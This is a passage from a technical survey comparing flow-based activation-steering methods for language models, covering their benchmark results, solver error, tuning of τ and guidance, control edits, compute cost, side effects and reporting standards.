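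The repair also takes a lot of compute. GLP for the larger Llama has 3.4 billion parameters and runs 19 times per token, so it does about eight times as much arithmetic as the language model. Luo and colleagues suggest reducing the loss of information by giving the denoiser the clean activation as an extra input.

### Training a flow through the language model

FLAS, short for Flow-based Activation Steering, starts its flow at the unedited activation and involves no noise. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network v that reads an activation and a description c, and apply it in N Euler steps. For k from 0 to N − 1, the update is

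a ← a + (T/N) · v(a, kT/N, c)

T sets how far the flow runs and therefore how strong the edit is. If v always returned the same vector d, the result would be ordinary steering, a + Td.

The network is a single transformer-style block. Its input is the description, processed by the language model's first two layers, and it can also use the activations of earlier tokens. During training, the program edits the activations at one layer, lets the language model continue, and measures the probability the model assigns to a desired answer. It then adjusts the block to raise that probability. This requires only examples of the wanted behaviour. Each training example uses a random T between 0.5 and 2.

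FLAS's training does not specify a path or a distribution for the edited activations to match. FLAS learns its velocities together with its solver, so with N = 3, training optimizes them to produce good text after exactly three steps, whether or not those steps approximate a smooth path. In UniSteer, by contrast, the trained network defines a path, and more Euler steps approximate it more closely.

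Jin and colleagues trained models with different N and tested them on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at T = 2, using 100 AxBench concepts absent from the training data. Scores again run from 0 to 2.

| Steps N | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.790 to 0.884 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.928 to 1.010 |
| 3 | 1.015 | 0.968 to 1.060 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.936 to 1.024 |
| 5 | 1.011 | 0.962 to 1.058 |
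| 10 | 1.020 | 0.974 to 1.064 |

A second step clearly helps, a third helps a little, and further steps make no reliable difference. The dip at N = 4 is consistent with chance. These scores are weak evidence of how many steps inversion needs, because each row is a different trained model. Each extra step applies the same block again, much like making a network deeper. The low score for N = 1 therefore reflects what one application of the block can learn, not how badly one Euler step follows a known equation. Running the three-step model with ten steps would use it in a way it wasn't trained for.

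The edits work over a wide range of strengths. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, Jin and colleagues varied the strength, T, from 0.5 to 4, which is twice the highest value used in training. The concept score rose with T, while instruction following and fluency stayed high. Three older methods collapsed when their strength increased. On the smaller Gemma, the concept score reached 1.33 at T = 4, with fluency at 0.85.

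This stability depends on an extra training term that penalises the network when its last steps for different concepts point in the same direction. Without the term, the concept score on the smaller Gemma peaked at about 1.05 near T = 1.5 and then fell, and fluency dropped to about 0.2 at T = 4.

#### What the curved paths show

Jin and colleagues also traced the paths of the ten-step model. Edits for different concepts start in the same direction, then bend and separate. At T = 2 and T = 3, the late steps have cosines above 0.7 with one another but below 0.25 with the early steps.

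They conclude that effective steering requires curved edits in several steps. The evidence for this is weaker, because the language model receives only the endpoint, which a sufficiently capable network could reach in one step. The extra training term may also have contributed to the pattern, because it pushes concepts apart only in the last step, so their earlier steps can still be similar.

The edits also vary between tokens. The average cosine between the total edits at two tokens is 0.294, while a fixed steering vector would give 1. Removing the part of the block that reads earlier tokens lowered the score from 1.015 to 0.969, so coordination between tokens accounts for some of the effect, but not most of it.

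#### Comparison with prompting

On unseen concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 against 0.762 for prompting on the smaller Gemma, and 1.113 against 1.091 on the larger one. Only the first lead is convincing, because the second is about half the margin of error of a typical 100-concept test. The prompting scores also come from earlier work whose list of unseen concepts is not public. However, FLAS used the same T for every concept, while most older steering methods had their strength tuned for each concept.

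This performance took a lot of training data. FLAS learned from about 16,000 concepts, and smaller versions overtook prompting only once the number of training concepts reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. UniSteer's training corpus includes the much smaller Concept500 set, which may limit how well UniSteer handles new concepts. The two systems' AxBench scores cannot be compared because they come from different language models and concepts.

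A high score also does not mean an answer is true. When asked why city dwellers see few stars, a model steered towards "numerical references" wrote that "181,000 artificial lights illuminate the sky at night". The judge gave the answer full marks for following the instruction, and AxBench does not rate accuracy.

FLAS takes much less computation to run than a deep inversion. With three steps, it increased generation time by 52 per cent on the smaller Gemma and 39 per cent on the larger one. The block it adds has 98 million parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger. However, FLAS is trained only to make edits that produce the desired text, so nothing in its training keeps the activations near natural ones.

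### Turning verbose reasoning into concise reasoning

FlowSteer also starts at a real activation, but it keeps the flow-matching loss. In *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026) train a flow from activations of verbose reasoning, instead of from noise, to activations of concise reasoning. They tested it on models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters that write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

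Keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" identify reasoning steps in which the model reconsiders its work. Activations at the ends of these steps form the verbose group, and activations at the ends of steps that make direct progress form the concise group. Within each training batch, the program pairs verbose and concise activations that are close together, which makes the lines between them easier to learn.

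#### Scaling and stalled paths

A few activation values were far larger than the rest, so the usual standardisation by mean and standard deviation squeezed most other values into a narrow range. Li and colleagues instead subtract the median and divide by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They also use a loss that grows less steeply for large errors. With both changes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 78.6 per cent of problems in the MATH500 mathematics benchmark, but it solved less than 2 per cent if either change was removed.

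GLP trained successfully with ordinary standardisation, so this failure does not always occur. GLP may have avoided it by leaving out the special token that opens each document, where language models often have extreme activations. Anyone training a flow on a new model should check for such values first.

Another difficulty is that the two groups of activations lie close together, and pairing neighbours makes many of the target velocities nearly zero. Some activations then hardly move. To push them along, Li and colleagues add a guidance vector g, which points towards values more typical of concise than of verbose reasoning:

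da/dt = v + ηg − (v · ḡ)ḡ

Here ḡ is g scaled to length 1, and η sets the strength. Along ḡ, the two terms containing v cancel and leave a speed of η‖g‖, so the guidance formula alone determines how fast an activation moves in that direction. The network controls only the motion at right angles to ḡ. This differs from the paper's description of the last term as reducing the guidance where the learned flow already moves well.

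Guidance nevertheless helped in most tests. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, it raised the number the smallest model solved from four to ten (13.3 to 33.3 per cent). Guidance strengths between 0.85 and 1.15 worked best on the two benchmarks where Li and colleagues tried a wider range, and accuracy often fell at 2.0.

#### An adaptive solver

FlowSteer uses Dopri5, a solver that adjusts its step size as it runs, so the number of steps varies. Dopri5 makes two estimates of each step with different accuracy, and if they differ by more than a set tolerance, here 0.001, it tries a shorter step. An activation on a nearly straight path therefore needs fewer network runs than one on a sharply curved path. The published ablations cover scaling, loss and guidance but not the solver, so they do not show whether a few Euler steps would have worked as well.

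#### Accuracy and speed

The table shows averages over five benchmarks in mathematics and programming. SEAL is an earlier method that adds a fixed vector at the same tokens and layer.

| Model | Measure | Unedited | SEAL | FlowSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Accuracy | 44.2% | 56.5% | 58.0% |
| 1.5B | Tokens per answer | 6,936 | 5,341 | 5,083 |
| 7B | Accuracy | 68.5% | 73.1% | 74.5% |
| 7B | Tokens per answer | 5,327 | 4,605 | 4,181 |
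| 32B | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.4% | 87.1% |
| 32B | Tokens per answer | 5,446 | 5,072 | 4,922 |

Most of the improvement on the two smaller models comes from steering in general, since a fixed vector achieves much of it. The lead over SEAL is larger on the 32-billion-parameter model, but nearly all of it comes from solving five more problems on AIME24 and three more of the 40 on AMC23. Each result comes from a single run.

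FlowSteer edits only the tokens that mark a blank line between reasoning steps, so it slows generation only slightly. The 7-billion-parameter model generated 36.9 tokens per second with FlowSteer and 37.8 without it. Because its answers were shorter with FlowSteer, the average time per answer fell from 141 to 113 seconds. An inversion editor could also avoid most of its network runs by editing only selected tokens, if that is enough to change the target behaviour.

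### Climbing the ratio of two densities

ODESteer needs no neural network of its own. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, collect activations from wanted and unwanted answers and estimate

r(a) = log( p₊(a) / p₋(a) )

where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of the two groups. The estimate comes from logistic regression on combinations of the activation's coordinates, so the direction in which r rises fastest changes from place to place. Starting at the unedited activation, the program takes ten Euler steps in that direction, each of length T/10.

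If r were a linear function, the direction would be the same for every activation, and any number of steps would give ordinary steering. Zhao and colleagues could therefore separate the benefit of a direction that depends on the activation from the benefit of taking several steps. The table gives their TruthfulQA scores, which are the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative answers.

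| Language model | Linear method | One nonlinear step | Ten Euler steps | Fourth-order solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 34.7 | 40.8 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.4 | 58.1 | 59.9 | 60.2 |
| Llama 8B | 54.4 | 62.1 | 63.2 | 63.3 |

Choosing the direction for each activation adds 6 to 12 points. Taking ten steps adds only 1 to 2 more, and a more accurate solver adds at most 0.6, which is within the variation between runs. When Zhao and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1 to 20, scores rose slightly at first and then levelled off.

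The ODESteer ablation keeps the field fixed and changes only the solver, so unlike the FLAS ablation, it measures the effect of solver accuracy. However, the field is probably easy for a solver to follow. ODESteer does not pass through noise or have to return an activation to its starting value, which is where Euler inversion loses detail.

The distance T has a larger effect. If it is too short, the behaviour barely changes, and if it is too long, the text deteriorates. Suitable values were 3 to 4 on Mistral and 20 to 23 on Falcon, so a value that suits one language model can't be assumed to suit another.

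ODESteer also has no natural stopping point. A high ratio means that the activation is much more typical of wanted answers than of unwanted ones, but the activation could still be very unlikely in both groups. In the one-number example with equal spreads, the ratio keeps rising as the activation moves further in the same direction. Strong classifier-free guidance has the same weakness.

The method slows generation by only 7 to 9 per cent. When Zhao and colleagues fitted it to TruthfulQA and tested it on other tasks, Llama's accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell slightly, from 61.8 to 60.9 per cent. However, the method needs separate examples for each new behaviour.

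### Moving on a sphere and checking the prompt

COBRAS also moves activations from an unwanted group towards a wanted one, but it keeps their length fixed. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) found that activation lengths at a given layer vary little, with standard deviations between 2.5 and 7.3 per cent of the mean in four language models. They therefore treat activations as points on a sphere and restore the original length after each edit. This stops activations from growing longer, as they do when a long vector is added, but an activation of normal length can still lie off the manifold.

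COBRAS chooses a direction by solving a Schrödinger bridge problem, which means finding the random paths that carry the unwanted group to the wanted group while departing as little as possible from undirected random motion. A standard iterative algorithm solves a version of this problem on the stored examples, so no network needs training. The solution gives each example a weight. An edit moves the activation towards the wanted examples and away from the unwanted ones, and nearby examples count for more.

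Two controls limit the edit. One weakens it when the activation already points in the desired direction:

strength = 1 / (1 + e^(2κ cos θ))

Here θ is the angle between the activation and the difference between the two groups' average activations, and κ sets how sharply the strength changes. With κ = 5, a cosine of −0.2 gives a strength of 0.88 and a cosine of 0.2 gives 0.12. The other control compares the prompt's activation with familiar examples and reduces or switches off steering if that activation is too unusual.

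Dalili and colleagues report that several strong earlier methods improved TruthfulQA answers but substantially harmed performance on MMLU and grade-school mathematics. COBRAS beat earlier methods in nearly all the paper's tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity, and largely preserved performance on unrelated tasks. Its check on the prompt may be the most useful part for other editing methods. Dalili and colleagues provide a simplified version of the check that works with existing steering methods, and inversion-based methods could use it to avoid applying edits to unrelated questions.

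### Following the difference between two velocities

FlowEdit uses the same kind of text-conditioned flow model as inversion editing and needs no further training. It works directly on D, the difference between the edited and the original data. In the notation used here, applied to an activation a, the procedure is

```
flowedit(a, source, target):
    D = 0
    t = τ
    repeat K times:
        noise = a fresh random vector
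        x = (1 − t) · noise + t · a
        D = D + h · (v(x + D, t, target) − v(x, t, source))
        t = t + h
    return a + D
```

The update has the same form as the *UltraEdit* equation given earlier. Inversion editing evaluates the source velocity along the original activation's path to noise, while FlowEdit evaluates it at a new mixture of activation and noise at every step.

As in that equation, D stays at zero if the two descriptions are the same. In FlowEdit this holds for any network, step size and draw of noise, so there is no round-trip error. It also holds with guidance, as long as both velocities use the same guidance scale.

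The one-number example shows what this could mean for activations. Suppose again that the source and target groups have means 0 and 1 and the same spread s. The difference between the velocities is then

1 + k(D − t), where k = (ts² − (1 − t))/σₜ²

The formula no longer contains the mixture x or its noise, so every activation moves by the same amount. With an exact solver, this amount equals the shift from exact inversion. The table gives an example for an activation of 1 with s = 1 and τ = 0.5. Its figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured on a language model.

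| Steps | Inversion editing with Euler | FlowEdit with Euler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| 15 | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| Exact | 1.29 | 1.29 |

FlowEdit and inversion editing both overshoot the shift with few steps, but inversion editing also shrinks the original deviation, so its results fall short of the exact value. The gap between the methods is much larger in narrow directions, where Euler inversion loses most of the deviation and FlowEdit keeps all of it.

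The noise matters when the groups have different spreads. If the target group has a spread of 0.5 instead of 1, FlowEdit moves an activation of 1 to about 1.22 on average, compared with 1.19 for exact inversion. With 15 steps and one noise draw per step, individual results have a standard deviation of about 0.05. Averaging several draws at each step would reduce this variation but require more network runs.

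Without guidance, FlowEdit needs two network runs per step, the same as inversion editing. Guiding only the target velocity raises this to three, again the same as inversion editing, and guiding both velocities raises it to four. FlowEdit therefore removes the reconstruction error without extra network runs in the simplest case, but it adds some randomness.

Later image editors such as FlowAlign also avoid inversion, and Atrash and Tirer's method of choosing a guidance scale for each image works with FlowEdit. Results on images do not show how well editing without inversion would preserve the meaning of a language model's answer.

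No published work appears to apply FlowEdit to language-model activations. A trained UniSteer model already provides both velocities, so trying it would require changing only the editing loop. The RECAST setting would be a natural place to start, because UniSteer's single forward step there begins at 0.9a, which lacks the noise the network saw in training. FlowEdit would give the network a mixture of activation and noise, as in training, and would not shrink the differences between activations in this example.

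### Which method suits which need

If a steering vector already works but damages the text, GLP's repair is the obvious choice when speed isn't important. It needs no labels for the behaviour, and one GLP can be used with many vectors at the same layer. A smaller steering strength is worth trying first, because it requires nothing extra.

FLAS has the best evidence for adding arbitrary concepts from a text description, especially on small language models, where it clearly beats prompting. It suits developers who can train on thousands of concepts and want fast edits afterwards. Users of larger models may want to compare it with prompting before doing that training.

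If the behaviour is fixed and there are examples of both wanted and unwanted answers, ODESteer is simple to fit and adds little delay. COBRAS is more suitable when the same language model must also handle unrelated prompts, because it can switch itself off. FlowSteer has a narrower use so far, but it is the only one of these systems with evidence that edits can shorten long reasoning without reducing average accuracy.

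Inversion editing is still a good option when one model has to handle many descriptions and the edit should keep as much of the original activation as possible. FlowEdit could meet the same need with less solver error, so both are worth testing on a UniSteer-style model. Shi and colleagues compared UniSteer with ODESteer, but not with GLP, FLAS, FlowSteer or COBRAS, so anyone choosing between inversion and most of these alternatives still has to use results from different language models and tasks.

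## Tuning and checking an edit in practice

The settings of an inversion edit affect one another, so it is sensible to tune the solver and its step size first, then the inversion time τ, then the guidance scale w. Long Euler steps make an edit stronger, so values of τ and w that work well with 2 steps may be too weak with 15. The inversion time comes before the guidance scale because guidance multiplies the description's effect, and τ determines how large that effect is.

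The first check, before any tuning, is to run the editing code with no flow steps, so that it reads each activation, rescales it and puts it back. At temperature 0, the language model should write the same text as it does without the editor. If it doesn't, the code probably writes to a different layer from the one it reads, or has an error in its scaling.

### Settling the solver

Use the same description in both directions and no guidance (w = 1), so that any difference between an activation a and its reconstruction ã is solver error. The length of a − ã hides losses in narrow directions. A more sensitive test finds the principal directions of a large sample of activations, subtracts the sample's mean from a and ã, and computes for each direction u

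share kept = Σ (a · u)(ã · u) / Σ (a · u)²

The sums run over the sample, and the share should be close to 1 in every direction.

To check whether the lost detail matters, one can replace the activations in unseen text with their reconstructions and measure how much the next-token loss rises. For comparison, the half-noise test of Luo and colleagues raised the larger Llama's loss by 0.05. An inversion to τ = 0.5 on standardised activations should raise the loss by less than that on the same model. If it raises it by more, it preserves less useful information than adding fresh noise does, so the backward run wastes computation.

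Next, double the number of steps twice. The table applies this to the one-number examples with τ = 0.5, using the formulas given earlier.

| Steps each way | Shift of an activation of 0, s = 1 | Deviation kept after a round trip, s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.308 | 8% |
| 30 | 0.300 | 24% |
| 60 | 0.297 | 50% |
| Exact | 0.293 | 100% |

For s = 1, the second doubling changes the result about half as much as the first, as it should for Euler steps. The remaining error is then about as large as the last change. For s = 0.01, the second doubling changes the result more than the first (26 points against 16). The steps are therefore still much too long, which a single doubling could not show.

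The same comparison is useful for the language model's output, preferably using next-token probabilities on a fixed text, because in free generation one changed word can alter everything after it. If the probabilities barely change, the remaining solver error may be harmless even when some narrow directions lose detail.

The step size should stay fixed while τ varies. With steps of 1/20, an edit to τ = 0.9 takes 2 steps each way and one to τ = 0.5 takes 10. Using 10 steps for both would change the solver's accuracy along with the depth. Strong guidance also needs shorter steps, so the doubling test should be repeated with guidance once w is chosen. If the result changes noticeably, the steps need to be shorter and w needs to be tuned again.

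### Choosing τ and w

Tuning starts with a few inversion times and little guidance. The inversion is too deep if the answers lose the user's topic even at a low w, and probably too shallow if raising w hardly changes the text. The few inversion times that remain each need their own sweep of w.

Comparing inversion times at one value of w would be misleading. In the one-number example with equal spreads and s = 1, these three settings all move an activation by 2.34 times the gap between the source and target means:

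- τ = 0.7 with w = 29
- τ = 0.5 with w = 8
- τ = 0.4 with w = 5.3

Their effects on a real activation could still differ. A plot of trait strength against coherence, like the one for Persona, allows a fair comparison because it shows which setting keeps the text more coherent at the same trait strength. Each point should average all the responses, including incoherent ones. A setting is a poor choice if another scores higher on both axes.

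Anyone using the plot still has to choose between a stronger trait and better text. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama towards honesty after instructing it to deceive in the system prompt. They considered only settings that kept at least 90 per cent of the baseline's coherence, and chose the one that produced the strongest trait.

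They also measured how probable the steered text was under the unsteered model, which checks fluency without relying on a judge's scores. But language models give high probability to repeated text, so a response stuck in a loop can still score as fluent. Counting repeated phrases catches this failure.

### Comparing edits with natural activations

Edited activations may be abnormal even if the response is coherent. The simplest check is to compare their lengths with those of real activations at the same layer. If lengths vary as little as they did in the COBRAS experiments, an edited activation 20 per cent longer than average is about three to eight standard deviations above the mean.

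Another check is to compare the spread of edited activations across tokens with the natural spread. A much smaller spread suggests that guidance has pushed different tokens towards the same point. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss under GLP could flag unusual activations, which would give a further check for models that have a trained GLP.

The length of the edit a′ − a should also be compared with the size of natural changes in activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured one such change: how far an activation moves when a prompt's examples demonstrate a task correctly instead of in scrambled form. The steering vectors for the same tasks were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. At full length, the vectors produced 54 per cent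 of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at every remaining layer in Qwen, and 82 per cent in Llama. Shortened to the natural length, they produced 1 per cent in Qwen and 2 per cent in Llama.

Steering can therefore succeed without recreating the activation the model would naturally have. The study covered one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there, so the ratios may not be typical. Evaluations of an inversion editor should still include this ratio, because staying close to natural activations is the editor's main claimed advantage over a steering vector.

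### Control edits

Three controls help to separate the effect of the description from other effects of editing.

The first uses the source description as the target, at the chosen w. Since this requests no change, a drop in coherence measures the damage from guidance and the solver.

Another control replaces the target with an irrelevant description, such as "Mention rivers" in a test of "Be evil". It uses a value of w that gives these edits the same average length as the real ones. If the "evil" score rises about as much as it does with the real edits, the edit isn't specific to the description.

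The last control adds an ordinary steering vector d of the same size. *LocUS* (2026) matches two steering methods by the ratio of their total lengths. For an inversion edit at one layer, this gives

α = average of ‖a′ − a‖ over tokens / ‖d‖

If the edits have an average length of 6 and d has a length of 2, α is 3. The vector may work better at another strength, so it also helps to compare the two methods on the trait–coherence plot with α tuned freely. If the vector does as well, the flow model isn't worth using.

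Random directions are a weaker control than an irrelevant description. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), contrastive activation addition raised the probability of the intended answers by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while random directions of the same length and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. But when Shih and colleagues tried other meaningful directions of the same length, three of them affected their Qwen model at least as strongly as the correct vector did, while a random direction had less than a third of the correct vector's effect. Their Llama model responded only to the correct vector.

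### Counting the cost

As counted earlier, an edit takes 3K network runs per token with K steps each way and guidance only on the forward run. The table applies this count to UniSteer's settings and also includes two other flow-based editors.

| Method and setting | Backward runs | Forward runs | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniSteer, RECAST | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 |
| UniSteer, TruthfulQA | 10 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 30 |
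| UniSteer, Persona | 15 | 2 × 15 = 30 | 45 |
| UniSteer, AxBench | 30 | 2 × 30 = 60 | 90 |
| FLAS | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| GLP repair | 0 | 19 | 19 |

The totals count runs of networks of very different sizes, so they do not give relative speeds.

On one A100 processor, Jin and colleagues found that FLAS raised the time per token from 34.1 to 51.8 milliseconds on the smaller Gemma and from 57.2 to 79.5 on the larger one. Each step added about 6 to 7 milliseconds. On the smaller Gemma, HyperSteer raised the time to process the prompt from 35.0 to 124.1 milliseconds but added almost nothing per token afterwards.

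Shi and colleagues report no timings for UniSteer. If each run of its network also took 6 milliseconds, the AxBench setting would add 540 milliseconds per token. Computing the two forward velocities of each step in parallel could reduce this to about 360 milliseconds, but the steps have to run one after another.

### Choosing settings on separate data

Choosing all settings on a validation set, freezing them, and running the test set once avoids the bias that comes from choosing them on the test questions.

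Raj applied this procedure to four language models and seven behaviours. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer using validation questions, then looked for the strength that gave the largest gain without losing too much capability. The limit was a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three tests, covering general knowledge, school science and common sense. A strength qualified only if the entire 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss in accuracy was below the limit.

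The gains averaged 12.5 points on validation questions and 12.4 on new ones, but the limits on lost capability were less reliable. On new questions, only 9 of 24 frozen settings passed the tests of both behaviour and capability with a limit of 1 point, compared with 40 of 55 with a limit of 3 points and 43 of 56 with a limit of 5. Raj notes that some failures at 1 point may reflect statistical uncertainty instead of real damage. This suggests reserving enough new questions to test an inversion editor's effect on capability as well as on the target trait.

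Small test sets also make it hard to choose between neighbouring values of w. In the FLAS experiments, the average scores for different concepts had a standard deviation of 0.24 on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. If an inversion editor's scores vary as much, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ±0.15 for an average over ten concepts and ±0.05 for an average over 100. Testing every setting on the same concepts narrows the margin for comparisons between settings.

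### Side effects in recent steering studies

Limiting the damage on a few tests does not protect other abilities. When Raj tested the settings chosen with the 3-point limit on grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. With only 64 questions, the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 per cent on average, and rose more when the steering vector was longer relative to the activations.

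Settings chosen on multiple-choice questions can also fail in open-ended writing. Steering towards or away from sycophancy worked as intended in both formats, but steering in either direction on hallucination raised the open-ended score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Some steered responses didn't stop after 4,096 tokens. Validation prompts should therefore require the same kind of output as the intended use.

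Herbster and colleagues found that adding the same vector to every token caused heavy repetition in conversations of 5 to 10 turns. They also tested two selective methods, which leave a token alone if its activation already lies on the desired side of a boundary. These methods recovered much of the desired behaviour, with less repetition and less harm to general capabilities. An inversion editor could use a similar boundary to decide which tokens to edit.

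An edit can raise the concept score but weaken the answers. Yang and colleagues found that FLAS raised concept expression by 1.06 points on the smaller Gemma, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But relevance to the user's instruction fell by 0.67 points with FLAS and by only 0.11 with prompting. Part of FLAS's loss may be because Yang and colleagues trained it on only 500 concepts, far fewer than Jin and colleagues used. In four languages other than English, its gain in concept expression fell to 0.47.

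Steering doesn't always reduce capability. *YaPO* (2026) reports that several methods for steering a model towards particular cultures left its scores on the knowledge test MMLU close to the unsteered baseline. None of these studies tested inversion editing, so its side effects need to be measured separately, at the settings the user intends to use.

### What a paper should report

Values such as τ = 0.5 and w = 20 do not define an edit by themselves. To make an edit reproducible, a paper should state:

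- the direction of flow time, because a value of 0.9 means a shallow edit if activations are at t = 1 and a deep one if they are at t = 0;
- the step grid, with every flow time listed, because a stated number of steps may really be the number of grid points, as it is for GLP;
- the solver, including any correction to its velocities;
- the inversion time τ for each benchmark;
- the exact wording of the source condition, or a statement that it is the null label;
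- the guidance formula and whether it applies to the backward run, the forward run or both;
- the mean and standard deviation used to standardise each coordinate, or a statement that the flow uses raw activations;
- the values of w tried, the data used to compare them, the rule for choosing one and the final choice.
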